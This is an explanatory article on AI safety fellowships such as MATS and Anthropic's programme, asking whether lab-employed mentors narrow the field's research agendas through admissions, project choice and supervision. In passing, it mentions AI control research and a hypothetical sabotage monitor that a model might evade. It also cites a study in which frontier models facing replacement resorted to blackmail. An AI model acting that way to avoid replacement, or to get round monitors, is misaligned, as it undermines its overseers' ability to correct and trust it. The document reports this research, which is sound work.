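# Lab-employed mentors in AI safety fellowships and the convergence of research agendas

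## Safety fellowships and who mentors in them

An AI safety fellowship is a paid, fixed-term programme in which a newcomer to the field does a research project under an experienced researcher's supervision. Fellowships last from ten weeks to six months. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a system pursues aims nobody intended. The newcomer is called a fellow ("scholar" in older documents), the supervisor is called a mentor, and the job a fellow takes afterwards is called a placement.

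Many mentors work mainly at a lab, meaning a company that trains frontier AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Some people worry that these mentors pass their companies' research priorities on to the next generation. Others answer that the mentors introduce people to good problems they would never otherwise encounter. A mentor's employer may affect the field less than who funds the research, how short the programmes are and which jobs are open at the end.

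Researchers usually train by doing a PhD, which takes years and starts with finding a university supervisor who works on the right subject. A fellowship requires much less up front. Anthropic doesn't require a PhD, machine learning experience or publications for its own programme. MATS, a nonprofit that runs a large independent programme, gives education and seniority little weight in its biggest track. Fellows in that track have ranged from undergraduates to senior industry researchers. Neel Nanda, who mentors at MATS on the side, leads Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he says that five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had almost no background in that subfield. Some people do a fellowship in the middle of a PhD. In a testimonial in ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2024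 fellow credits the Cambridge programme with advancing the safety side of a doctoral project.

Places are hard to get, even though the entry requirements are light. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's tenth cohort, in summer 2026, according to *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, an online analysis of the programme's admissions. The cohort had room for 120, so roughly one applicant in eighteen got in.

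Applicants to MATS apply to streams, each of which is one mentor or a group of mentors with a shared research focus. In *Summer 2026*, MATS compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. Applicants rank streams and mentors rank applicants, so a fellow's later work may resemble the mentor's because the fellow was already interested in the same topic, such as interpretability, and chose a mentor who worked on it. This is a selection effect. If the mentoring itself produced the resemblance, it is an influence effect. A list of who worked with whom isn't enough to distinguish selection from influence.

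### What mentors do, and what they might pass on

MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between, but the time varies a lot by mentor. Two to three hours is not unusual at the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that works on theory. Turner and Cloud write in *Team Shard* that each of them meets with each fellow for about 45 minutes a week, and that the whole team also meets. Another mentor says in a MATS stream description that they prefer a hands-off style, with half an hour to an hour of meetings a week and advice that the fellow is free to ignore.

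A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week over twelve weeks spends twelve hours with them, while a full-time fellow works about 480 hours in that time. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help with planning and obstacles. If mentors strongly influence fellows, they probably do so mostly through a few decisions, especially the choice of project. In many streams, fellows choose from projects that the mentors proposed.

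A mentor might pass on an agenda, meaning a connected set of research questions with preferred methods and a view of why the answers matter. In AI control, for example, researchers assume that a model may be working against the people who run it, ask which safeguards would still prevent a disaster, and test those safeguards by attacking them. The theory track at MATS includes very different agendas. MATS describes the track's aim as durable conceptual progress on matters like agency and trust, on the bet that experiments with today's models will not settle the hardest questions.

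Research taste, which is harder to define, is a researcher's judgement of which questions are worth asking and what counts as a good answer. MATS's working definition is knowing which experiments are worth running. Suppose two fellows both want to detect when a language model is lying. One spends a month training a detector on the model's internal activity. The other first checks whether asking the model a few follow-up questions catches just as many lies, and drops the detector if it does. The two fellows share an agenda but differ in taste. MATS now does some of the sorting by taste itself, by testing applicants to its empirical track before they reach a mentor.

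Agenda convergence happens when a field's researchers come to work on a narrower range of agendas over time. If a hundred researchers are divided evenly among ten agendas, and ten years later eighty of them work on three, the field has converged. The term describes the whole field, so one fellow taking up a mentor's topic isn't evidence of convergence. Even a whole cohort doing so isn't evidence if other programmes are sending people into other topics at the same pace.

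### The programmes

MATS began in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and therefore a weak source. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars. The program still ran twice a year, for ten weeks at a time, in summer 2025, and moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. MATS counted 446 fellows over its first four years when it advertised the summer 2026 cohort, and 631 alumni when it was recruiting for winter 2027.

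The number of mentors has grown faster than the number of fellows. Longterm Wiki gives 98 fellows and 57 mentors for summer 2025, and MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026. If the Longterm Wiki figures are right, the number of fellows per mentor fell from 1.7 to 1.2 in a year. MATS also announced in spring 2026 that its autumn cohort would add tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations, and there are now seven tracks.

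MATS's funding for fellows has also grown. Fellows in the summer 2026 cohort got a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for compute, the rented processing power needed for experiments on AI models, over twelve weeks. Fellows in winter 2027 will get $6,400 a month, also for twelve weeks, with compute budgets of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 a month in technical streams. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. After the main programme, fellows can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about three quarters of them have gone on to one. Most fellows therefore spend nine months or more in the programme, and the twelve hours of contact calculated above are only the first part of the total.

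Anthropic runs its own fellowship. In late 2024 it announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, with a first cohort in March 2025. At the time it gave two reasons that are somewhat in tension: outside collaborators had sped up progress on the company's own safety priorities, and safe AI needs "a diversity of perspectives". The programme now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Compute funding is about $15,000 a month, close to what MATS offers its technical streams for winter 2027. All the mentors are Anthropic researchers. Fellows are not Anthropic employees, but Anthropic says they work on some of its own highest priorities in safety research.

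OpenAI followed with a pilot that started on 14 September 2026 and ends on 5 February 2027. It offers fellows a monthly stipend, compute, mentoring by its staff and desk space in Berkeley, and in return expects a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset (OpenAI, 2026). The other programmes also want legible outputs, meaning results that outsiders can quickly recognise and credit. Anthropic aimed from the outset for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author, and reports that over 65% have published something from their fellowship. OpenAI's fellows get credits for using its models but no access to internal systems, so any who need to look inside a model will have to use one with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, inspect and modify.

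Google DeepMind researchers mentor through MATS. MATS's *Google DeepMind* stream is based in London and studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that conflict with its developers'.

ERA has weaker ties to the labs. It has supported more than 200 fellows across its programmes since at least 2022. It says fellows take ownership of a research problem and have room to form their own views on it, though most programmes would probably claim something similar. ERA differs more clearly in subject. By one outside account from 2024, about two thirds of its fellows that year were to work on governance, including its technical side, where labs have less of an advantage than in experiments on large models. The Centre for the Governance of AI and RAND, both research organisations outside the labs, run fellowships in the same area and compete with MATS for mentors. A programme's mix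 of mentors therefore depends partly on who accepts. Ahead of its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 cohorts, MATS approached 25 governance and policy researchers, and seven expressed interest. MATS thought this was partly because the governance fellowships had already drawn on most of the available people.

### How many mentors work at a lab

There seems to be no published figure for the share of mentors whose main job is at a lab, so it has to be counted from program lists. The newest list, MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* for winter 2027, has 56 distinct streams, many of which appear under two or three tracks.

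A mentor counts here as lab-employed if MATS lists a lab as their employer, even if they also have a university post. Sam Bowman, who is on leave from a professorship at New York University to lead a group at Anthropic, counts. Roger Grosse is not on the winter list, but he would also count, since his MATS entry, *Roger Grosse*, lists Anthropic as his employer and "Associate Professor" as his title. In a stream with mentors from several organisations, each person counts separately. Anyone whose employer is unclear counts as outside the labs, so the number of lab-employed mentors is a minimum.

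The labs' role looks minor when measured by number of streams. Four of the 56 streams (7%) have only lab-employed mentors. These are Anthropic's stream, Nanda's, the scheming stream of Victoria Krakovna at Google DeepMind, and that of Tomek Korbak, whom MATS's *OpenAI Control & Oversight* lists as an OpenAI employee. A fifth stream has both lab-employed and independent mentors. MATS's *Team Shard* lists Alex Turner as an independent researcher and Alex Cloud as working at Anthropic. Joshua Engels, a former fellow of Nanda's, now leads a stream too. If he works at a lab, six streams (11%) have at least one lab-employed mentor.

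But streams are a poor unit, because MATS's *Anthropic* stream alone has eleven mentors. With Nanda, Krakovna, Korbak and Cloud, there are 15 identifiable lab-employed mentors. The total number of mentors is less certain, because some streams list only an organisation's name. Counting one mentor for each of those gives a total of at least 79, which would make the lab-employed share 19%. If the cohort instead has about 100 mentors, as in summer 2026, the share is 15%. Both figures would be higher if some of the unidentified mentors also work at labs.

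All 15 are in the empirical track, which is for hands-on experiments with models. That track has about 50 mentors by the same minimum count, so close to a third of them could be lab employees. None have been identified so far in the theory, governance or biosecurity tracks. The count can also change sharply from one cohort to the next. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes a stream with several OpenAI mentors that is missing from the winter list, and MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream* pools mentors from both companies under a single application.

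For an earlier date there is an indirect route. In 2024 MATS gave some figures about its winter 2023–24 cohort while answering critics who suspected that fellows wanted lab jobs for the prestige. Mentors had rated each fellow out of ten for "value alignment", which is roughly how firmly the wish to reduce AI risk, as opposed to personal convenience, drives the person's work. Mentors put 15% of fellows at 5 or lower, and 63% of this group had a lab-employed mentor. Of the other 85%, 27% did. The share of all rated fellows with a lab-employed mentor is then

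0.15 × 0.63 + 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.0945 + 0.2295 ≈ 0.32

or about 32%. MATS did not publish that number. It is arithmetic on rounded percentages, though the rounding can move it by less than one point.

Two other figures from the same exchange allow a rough check. Lab-employed mentors rated 78% of their fellows at 6 or higher, and other mentors 90%. If *s* is the share of fellows with a lab-employed mentor, then 0.78*s* + 0.90(1 − *s*) should equal the overall share, 0.85, which gives *s* ≈ 0.42. This estimate is much less reliable, because rounding alone allows anything from a third to a half, and MATS may have averaged over mentors instead of fellows. A third looks like a fair estimate, though the true share may have been higher. MATS had no obvious motive to shade these numbers, since the argument was about motivation, not how many mentors the labs supplied. But MATS called this cohort the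 most dominated by empirical research of any it had run, with 44% of fellows in interpretability, so other cohorts of that period may well have had fewer lab-employed mentors.

These figures don't show a drop from 32% to between 15% and 19%, because the older figure is a share of fellows and the newer one is a share of mentors. Mentors differ widely in how many fellows they take. The average in summer 2026 was 1.2, but Nanda has taken about 60 over the years, including eight in summer 2025. A few lab-employed mentors with groups that size could supervise a third of a cohort while making up a sixth of its mentors.

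The lab-run programmes affect the overall share of fellows with lab-employed mentors more than any refinement of the MATS count could, because all of their fellows have such a mentor. Anthropic has taken about 200 fellows in under two years, roughly a third as many as MATS has in five. If the 32% figure held for every MATS cohort, which nobody has shown, about 200 of the 631 MATS alumni had a lab-employed mentor. Together with Anthropic's 200, they make up a little under half of everyone who has been through the two programmes, counting twice anyone who did both. Adding ERA's 200 or so fellows, and also assuming that hardly any of them had a mentor at a lab, lowers the share to about 40%.

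## How a mentor's agenda reaches a fellow

Lab employees may supervise close to half of all fellows, but that matters little unless it changes what the fellows go on to do. How much of a mentor's agenda a fellow takes on depends on several decisions made by different people. Someone picks the mentors, the mentors and a central review pick the fellows, and then someone picks the project. The mentor then supervises the fellow for months, and fellows are rewarded at the end for work that the mentor thinks is good.

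### Choosing mentors

Anthropic and OpenAI draw the mentors for their fellowships from their own staff, so a fellow there meets roughly the range of agendas inside the company. MATS has to choose among prospective mentors, because far more researchers want to mentor than it has room for. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied and together wanted about 223 fellows, while MATS had planned for 80 fellows. For the following summer, 115 prospective mentors applied.

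MATS staff don't claim to be experts in every branch of the field, so they left most of the judging to advisers. They invited about 30 people from a list of about 100, and 12 were available. The advisers came from safety nonprofits, lab safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Six worked on interpretability, six on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and only one on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Most advisers worked in several fields, so these groups overlap. Advisers mostly rated applicants in areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 10, and could suggest how many fellows each applicant should have. The median applicant had four ratings.

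MATS generally accepted applicants whose ratings averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its panel still had biases. In neglected areas it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. This discretion matters most for agendas that divide opinion. If two advisers give an applicant 9 and two give 4, the average is 6.5 and acceptance depends on MATS's discretion, whereas an applicant who gets 7 from all four would generally be accepted. MATS also accepted one latecomer because that person was very prominent in the field.

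Interpretability had the most mentor applicants, but MATS accepted only 7 of 24 (29%). It accepted 11 of 18 in oversight and control (61%), 8 of 14 in evaluations (57%), and 6 of 15 (40%) in both governance and "agency", the track that includes agent foundations. Some of the resulting variety among mentors was lost when MATS assigned fellows, mainly according to the advisers' ratings and recommendations and how many fellows each mentor wanted. The seven interpretability mentors got 18 fellows, and the six governance mentors got 8. The median fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one in summer 2024, so more fellows worked in larger groups under one agenda.

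MATS calls this system a "chain of trust." It selects advisers, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select their own projects. Its published description gave the advisers' fields but not their names. One commenter objected that outsiders couldn't audit the chain from aggregate information like this, and that names would make particular people accountable. MATS replied that anonymity leads to honest ratings, as in academic peer review. The commenter answered that peer review was not anonymous for most of the history of science, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to go public. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers and said the other two had asked not to be named.

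Two of the ten, Nanda of Google DeepMind and Ethan Perez of Anthropic, work at labs, and both mentor at MATS. Even if the two unnamed advisers also work at labs, lab employees made up only a third of the panel, so they did not dominate it. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any rating that an adviser gave to themselves. Ratings of colleagues and friends are harder to check. The individual ratings remain private, so outsiders can't tell whether lab advisers preferred lab applicants.

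### Choosing fellows

Until recently, mentors chose their fellows more or less alone. MATS told candidates in its 2025 call for applications that each mentor would review applications independently, judging them mostly by the answers to that mentor's questions and by relevant research experience. It added that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones. Candidates who took that advice would have studied one mentor's agenda closely before getting in.

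For summer 2026 MATS introduced a central review. Most of the public detail comes from MATS (2026), an unsigned website with 31 analyses of the programme's admissions. The site almost certainly comes from inside MATS, because it uses applications and mentor evaluations from several cohorts and recommends changes to the next round. It also cites a memo by a Chris Ackerman and some labelling by a Sanyu, and MATS lists a research manager called Chris and a Sanyu who runs the application process. Mentions of a file called CLAUDE.md suggest that the site was written with a lot of help from Anthropic's coding assistant. The written summaries sometimes contradict the tables next to them, and the tables are the better guide. According to one summary, the bottom three fifths of applicants "essentially never" reached the final stage, but between 16% and 31% of each of those fifths did.

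The review worked like this. A language model screened out applicants who were clearly below a minimum standard, and then marked the rest against written criteria. For the empirical track, MATS combined the marks into one score, with the weights given in MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*:

score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1.0 if an applicant's experience is directly related to the streams they want to join, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. Technical execution is a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). The final score runs from 0 to 4.

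Two applicants to a control stream might both get 4 for research skills and 3 for everything else. If one has already worked on control, that applicant scores 2.0 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 3.5. If the other did equally good research in a distant field, such as ecology, that applicant scores 1.2 + 1.05 + 0.45 = 2.7. An applicant with direct experience and the same other marks would need only 2.4 for research skills to tie with the ecologist, so MATS in effect treats excellent research in a distant field as equal to middling research in the mentor's own.

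A gap of 0.8 could easily be decisive. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 29% of the top-scoring fifth of empirical applicants made at least one stream's ranked list, against 8% of the fifth below. MATS set the weights by judgement and later found that other relevance multipliers would have been barely any better at predicting which applicants the streams wanted. This shows that the discount for distant experience matches mentors' preferences. The programme had only just started, so MATS had no evaluations of the cohort to show whether outsiders do worse research once they are in.

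Relevance depends on the streams someone applies to, so a specialist in an unfashionable subject gets full credit if a mentor in that subject is taking fellows. The discount therefore doesn't favour the labs as such. But the formula tends to reproduce the mentors' existing mix of agendas, and it makes it harder for someone to arrive with a new one.

MATS's question about risks is more worrying in this respect. Applicants ranked different AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of the fifth of applicants with the closest match made a stream's list, compared with 3.8% of the fifth with the poorest match. Much of that difference arose before any stream looked at the applicants. A close match could only reflect having read more about AI safety, and better-read applicants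 may have been stronger in other ways too. But MATS considers the question an easy and effective screen, and its analysis recommends keeping it. An applicant with a carefully argued minority view of which risks matter most could be at a disadvantage before meeting a mentor.

Many empirical streams also used a common test of research taste, in which 393 applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 47% of those in the top grade made a stream's list, against 12% of those graded below expectations. Test results barely correlated with the central score (0.03), so the test measures something else. If many mentors rely on the same test, they will tend to pick people whose taste fits its marking scheme.

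Still, mentors did most of the actual choosing. The language model also gave streams a recommendation on each applicant. In the 9,143 recommendations covered by MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it recommended advancing the applicant 91% of the time, but streams ranked only 3% of the applicants it recommended to them. Streams also differed in what they looked for. In MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, interpretability streams favoured mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams put more weight on software engineering and soft skills.

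There's no real evidence on whether lab-employed mentors follow the central score more closely than others do. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* gives correlations for 25 streams, where +1 means that a stream ranked its applicants in exactly the order of their scores. Grosse's stream has a correlation of +0.88, the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream +0.71 and Krakovna's +0.61, but Korbak's is zero and Team Shard's is almost zero. These streams ranked only five to twelve people each, so only Grosse's correlation would pass a conventional significance test, and about one of the 25 streams should pass by chance.

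The two companies' joint stream also set its own test, a five-hour research engineering exercise that the mentors' side designed independently of MATS. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 people completed the exercise and six got offers. Results on the exercise had almost no correlation with the central score (0.05), though everyone who took it had already cleared several hurdles, which makes any correlation harder to detect. An engineering exercise favours people who are good at answering questions by running experiments, which is a methodological preference, even though it doesn't test whether applicants agree with Anthropic's or OpenAI's priorities.

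Nanda runs a separate selection process. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* follows 23 of his trainees who were also in the central pipeline. Fourteen failed the pipeline's second stage, but eight of those still made a stream's list, possibly his own. His process adds variety by giving people a second chance if the central formula undervalues them, but it also gives one lab-employed mentor's taste more weight than most mentors'.

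### Selection and influence

Applicants also choose streams. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 37% of the 108 people who accepted places in summer 2026 joined their first-choice stream, and 61% joined one of their top three. Mentors were looking for relevant experience. The selection effect is therefore probably large, with many fellows having a lot in common with their mentors on the first day.

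Measuring the influence effect requires knowing what the same fellows would have worked on without that mentor. Suppose ten people join an interpretability stream, and two years later nine of them work on interpretability. If seven of the nine would have done so anyway, the mentoring changed the direction of two people. But counting how many fellows end up in interpretability doesn't reveal how many would have done so anyway.

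The best available comparison is with people who wanted the same stream and narrowly missed it. MATS put about 63 applicants on its waiting list in summer 2026, and 24 fellows joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. If those 24 later work on the subject of the stream they joined rather than that of their first choice, that would be decent evidence of influence. This test would only work where the two subjects differ, and many applicants probably list several streams in one area.

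Selection can narrow the field even if no mentor changes a fellow's views. If people with a certain agenda keep failing to get fellowship places, they miss out on funding, training and contacts, and some will leave the field. The remedy would be to change who gets in, and telling mentors to be less directive wouldn't help.

### Choosing the project

Anthropic opens its MATS stream with a session where mentors pitch projects and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects out before they submit preferences, and they get their assignments in the second week. According to MATS, whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. A fellow who pitches an idea presumably still has to find an Anthropic researcher who wants to supervise it.

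The fellow chooses a project, but mostly from ideas that other people proposed. A week is enough to find out whether an experiment runs and whether the first results look promising. It's much harder for a newcomer to judge in that time whether the question is important, so the fellow mostly has to trust the pitcher's judgment about that.

Fellows used to have more options. According to MATS, dozens of researchers pitched at the same session in the joint stream with OpenAI, including people from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, and from other safety organisations. A fellow who entered through a lab-run stream could therefore have a primary mentor from outside the labs. This is a simple safeguard against a single company's priorities, and it requires little beyond the time of the people pitching.

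Anthropic's fellowship works in a similar way. Anthropic says that mentors pitch ideas, and that fellows choose one and shape it in close collaboration with the mentor. Fellows can influence the project a great deal, but it still has to fit the company's research priorities.

Other mentors leave the research question open. A participant in MATS's summer 2023 cohort said that some mentors wanted engineers to run their experiments, some wanted assistants to help develop an agenda, and some wanted people who could find their own line of research in the mentor's area. Some fellows struggled because they had expected more direction, while others were given a project and would have liked more say. MATS describes all of this as independent research with a mentor's guidance, so applicants can't tell much from the description about how free they will be.

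Mentors have a good practical reason to pitch projects. A fellow who spends four weeks of a twelve-week programme looking for a question has used a third of the time before the research starts, and an inexperienced researcher may well pick something unworkable. An experienced mentor has usually thought about which projects can produce a result in three months. Choosing projects this way also excludes questions that need a year of reading first, whoever employs the mentor.

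### How supervision teaches taste

Fellows in the joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream met their mentors weekly, and the primary mentor had the main say on key milestones. Much of what a fellow learns in such meetings is which objections the mentor is likely to raise. Suppose a fellow has built a monitor that catches 90% of a model's attempts at sabotage. One mentor might ask whether a model that knew about the monitor could get around it, while another might ask why the monitor works and lose interest if the fellow can't explain it. After ten meetings, the fellow will probably ask the mentor's question without being prompted.

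Fellows also learn from examples of work that the mentor's group admires. Anthropic shows applicants a project in which fellows put 16 frontier models into simulated companies and gave them access to sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some resorted to blackmail. A newcomer could reasonably conclude that a good result is a striking behaviour that appears in models from several developers. Someone who started with papers on agent foundations would get a very different idea, and might find the blackmail study vivid but shallow.

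Shared code also influences which questions fellows choose, though less obviously. Anthropic's mentors at MATS generally share infrastructure, which saves fellows a lot of work and makes some questions quicker to study than others. If existing code can run an experiment in two days, and a different question would need three weeks of programming first, most fellows with twelve weeks will choose the two-day experiment, even if nobody has argued that it addresses the better question. A mentor outside the labs with a mature codebase would have the same effect, though few could match the engineering that a lab can put into its tools.

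Nobody seems to have measured how much taste fellows pick up in these ways. Some fellows also have co-mentors who join project meetings and give feedback, which makes it easier to notice that the first mentor's standards are not the only ones. How much this helps depends on who the co-mentors are. The mentors listed for the current Anthropic stream all work for the same company, while the older joint stream could pair people from different organisations.

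### What fellows gain by continuing

Fellows have to apply for MATS's funded extension, but MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of applicants, so a fellow doesn't have to be a mentor's favourite to get one. The extension matters more because it can keep a fellow on the same topic. In the Anthropic stream, fellows frequently receive funding and further mentoring to finish the project they started, so a topic they chose after one week can take up a year or more.

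Mentors also rate their fellows. MATS asks for ratings on four dimensions, but it found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation. A mentor who thinks well of a fellow tends to rate everything highly. This could discourage fellows from disagreeing with a mentor, since one bad impression might lower every mark. But some mentors surely value disagreement, and there is no evidence on whether the ratings discourage it.

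A mentor's reference is worth having. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni what they thought the programme had done for them. Of the 106 respondents whose answers it analysed, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS said that connections and credentials came up more often than skills. That is true of the last three answers combined, but skills were the most common single answer. The survey was voluntary, and MATS thinks engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

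Admissions data suggest the same. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation made a stream's list in summer 2026, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the second group includes 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom MATS had filtered out early. Without them, its figure rises to about 8.9%. Part of the remaining gap must be because people with such referees have usually done safety research before. Even so, a newcomer has good reason to want a mentor who will vouch for them.

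Fellows in the Anthropic stream usually end up as first or joint first author of their paper. This is generous by the standards of many university groups, but it also means that fellows first become known for answering a question their mentor probably posed. Other researchers will write to them about that subject, and a second paper on it will be much easier than a first paper on something else. Fellows who hope to be hired by the mentor's company have a further reason to stay close to its interests.

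MATS reduces some of this by funding extensions itself. A fellow can continue doing research without first getting a job at a lab, and can work from a MATS office among people from other streams. It is unclear whether many fellows use the extra months to change direction.

### Two ways to fail

MATS's organisers have described two opposite risks for a programme like theirs. If newcomers ignore what experts know, the field fills up with naive, overconfident ideas, and people keep making the same basic mistakes. The field could also get stuck in its existing approaches and stop criticising them if newcomers simply defer to the experts.

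MATS generally doesn't take fellows without a mentor, and it tries to select people who can learn from one, to prevent naivety. It also wants fellows to examine their own assumptions and argue with their peers, to prevent deference. MATS's *Summer 2025* mentions seminars on varied technical and governance research, a research plan that fellows traditionally submit midway, and a symposium at the end. Earlier cohorts also had short talks and study groups run by the fellows.

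Living arrangements may expose fellows to opposing views more than the seminars do. MATS fellows share an office and housing, so someone in a control stream might eat dinner every night with someone who thinks control is a distraction. Over twelve weeks, that could mean far more hours of argument than the weekly mentor meetings provide. Fellows who work remotely or mostly spend time with others in their stream hear much less of this disagreement.

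Research managers could also offset a mentor's influence, since they work for MATS and not for the mentor. When MATS introduced this kind of support, it kept the role separate from evaluation so that fellows could raise problems they wouldn't take to their mentor. But a research manager's main job is to help the project succeed, and one who does it well may make the mentor's question look better than it is.

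Timing limits all of these safeguards. Fellows need a mentor to get in, so the mentor is there from the start, while seminars and arguments with housemates take weeks to have any effect. In the Anthropic stream, fellows have their projects by the second week. A fellow who decides in week six that a different question matters more would have to abandon half the programme's work and probably the paper too. Most will sensibly finish what they started, so the change of mind can only affect what they do next.

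## The case that lab mentors pass on lab priorities

People who worry about the labs' influence have mostly made their case in comments on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. None of them has set out the whole argument. Some were really discussing hiring, or how fast the field should grow. Put together, their claims run like this:

1. The organisers of a fellowship choose its mentors and fellows, so they largely decide what the fellows are interested in. Akash, a commenter who works in AI policy, made this point in 2024.
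2. Fellows who want a lab job have a reason to study what the labs study. This is also Akash's.
3. Newcomers learn how to judge research questions mainly from their mentor. Roman Leventov wrote about this in 2023, though he wasn't complaining about labs.
4. Lab employees have strong reasons to think well of lab research and to play down the risks of AI. One of Akash's fellow commenters supplied part of this premise. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, supplied the rest in 2025.
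5. Fellowships answer to funders, labs and local prestige, so they won't correct the bias as they grow. Another commenter argued this in reply to the same post as Habryka.
6. The labs neglect some of the questions that matter most. A commenter called Jeremy came closest to saying this about MATS.

If all six are true, then as fellowships grow, more of the field will work on lab priorities and important questions will go unstudied.

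### Akash on the programme's design

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, May 2024) describes a cohort of 63 fellows and 20 mentors. When MATS surveyed the fellows' career interests, the three most popular organisations were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash found this striking and suspected that most fellows could do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR (a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do) or by starting something new.

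MATS replied in the comments under the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that most of these fellows were working on agendas for which the labs have world-leading teams. Fellows seemed to like the idea of a government institute but preferred to continue with their existing agendas. MATS added that it ran the survey mainly to decide whom to invite to a career fair, so the answers were weak evidence of how many fellows wanted to found an organisation.

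Akash thought this was reasonable but suspected that causation ran both ways. People want to work at labs because they like the labs' research, but they also take up that research to improve their chances of being hired. For example, a fellow who would be equally happy studying interpretability or export controls on chips might pick interpretability because Anthropic is hiring. That fellow's survey answers would look the same as those of someone who has loved interpretability for years.

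Akash also objected to treating the fellows' interests as a given. MATS picks the mentors and the fellows, so it has a lot of influence over what the cohort cares about. ERA, by contrast, had chosen to emphasise governance. Akash guessed that MATS had too much interpretability and too little governance, and asked whether training people for the labs was the best use of such a programme. He admitted that working in policy might bias him. He also thought that labs could attract and pay for technical talent much more easily than governments.

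MATS had less choice than this suggests. In summer 2023 it approached seven hand-picked governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring. But Akash's point is stronger when applied to the changes MATS did plan. It intended to cut interpretability from 44% of fellows' research to 35% the following summer and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%, which would have moved their combined share only from 61% to 62%. Nanda, who thought lab safety teams were a good destination for fellows, said in the same discussion that oversight research generally needs a lot of compute and access to frontier models. A fellow who moved from interpretability to oversight would therefore have had about as much reason as before to want a lab job.

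Some people may also rule themselves out before MATS selects its fellows. In a comment on the November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, a newcomer without technical skills described looking for a mentor who would let them simply think about intelligence. Most mentors seemed to want particular hypotheses tested, and the newcomer was unsure about applying at all.

This argument is mainly about selection and doesn't depend on where the mentors work. Twenty university professors with the same interests could produce much the same cohort.

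### The dispute over value-alignment ratings

MATS tried to reassure Akash that fellows weren't simply after money or status. It cited the value-alignment ratings, in which mentors had given the median fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk.

Another commenter was not reassured because many of the mentors worked at labs or closely with them, so MATS was relying on the judgement of people who had taken the jobs in question.

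MATS replied that lab-employed mentors had been less generous, giving their fellows 7.3 on average while other mentors gave theirs 8.0. It suggested that lab mentors were stricter judges or that more of their fellows had weak commitment, and thought both were probably true. The critic thought the second explanation was much more likely. In the critic's view, the lab streams had a different pool of fellows, and a fair comparison would show that lab mentors were somewhat worse at spotting weak commitment.

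The averages can't settle this. Suppose lab mentors mark *s* points more strictly than other mentors would mark the same people. Then

real gap between the two pools of fellows = 0.7 − *s*

If *s* is 0.7, the two pools are equally committed and strictness explains the whole observed gap. If lab mentors are half a point too lenient, *s* is −0.5 and the real gap is 1.2 points. MATS could estimate *s* by asking lab-employed and other mentors to rate the same fellows, but it doesn't seem to have published any such ratings. The critic's explanation is at least as plausible as MATS's, since people who want lab jobs have an obvious reason to apply to lab mentors.

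But the ratings measure motivation, which is a poor guide to research priorities. A fellow can care deeply about AI risk and still adopt a lab's view of how to reduce it. The critic's more useful point was that lab researchers' jobs depend on not believing that working at a lab is harmful, though the critic didn't accuse them of indifference to the effects of their work. A mentor in that position might give excellent advice about experiments but poor advice about whether to join a lab. It's less clear that the mentor's advice about research topics would also be poor.

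### Leventov on learning by osmosis

Fellows could pick up lab mentors' priorities by "osmosis". In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which uses an earlier name for MATS, Leventov wrote that this is largely how university students learn what good research looks like from supervisors and peers. How well it works depends on the supervisor. It should work even less well in a fellowship, because fellows spend months with a mentor rather than the years a student has with a supervisor.

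He therefore wanted MATS to teach research strategy and the philosophy of science directly. In the previous cohort's seminars, he found one debate about how much to invest in interpretability, one session on technical writing and almost nothing else on the subject.

MATS had already run several research strategy workshops in winter 2022–23, and its support staff had helped fellows with strategy one to one. When MATS pointed this out, Leventov accepted that it was already doing most of what he wanted, though he hadn't been able to tell from the outside.

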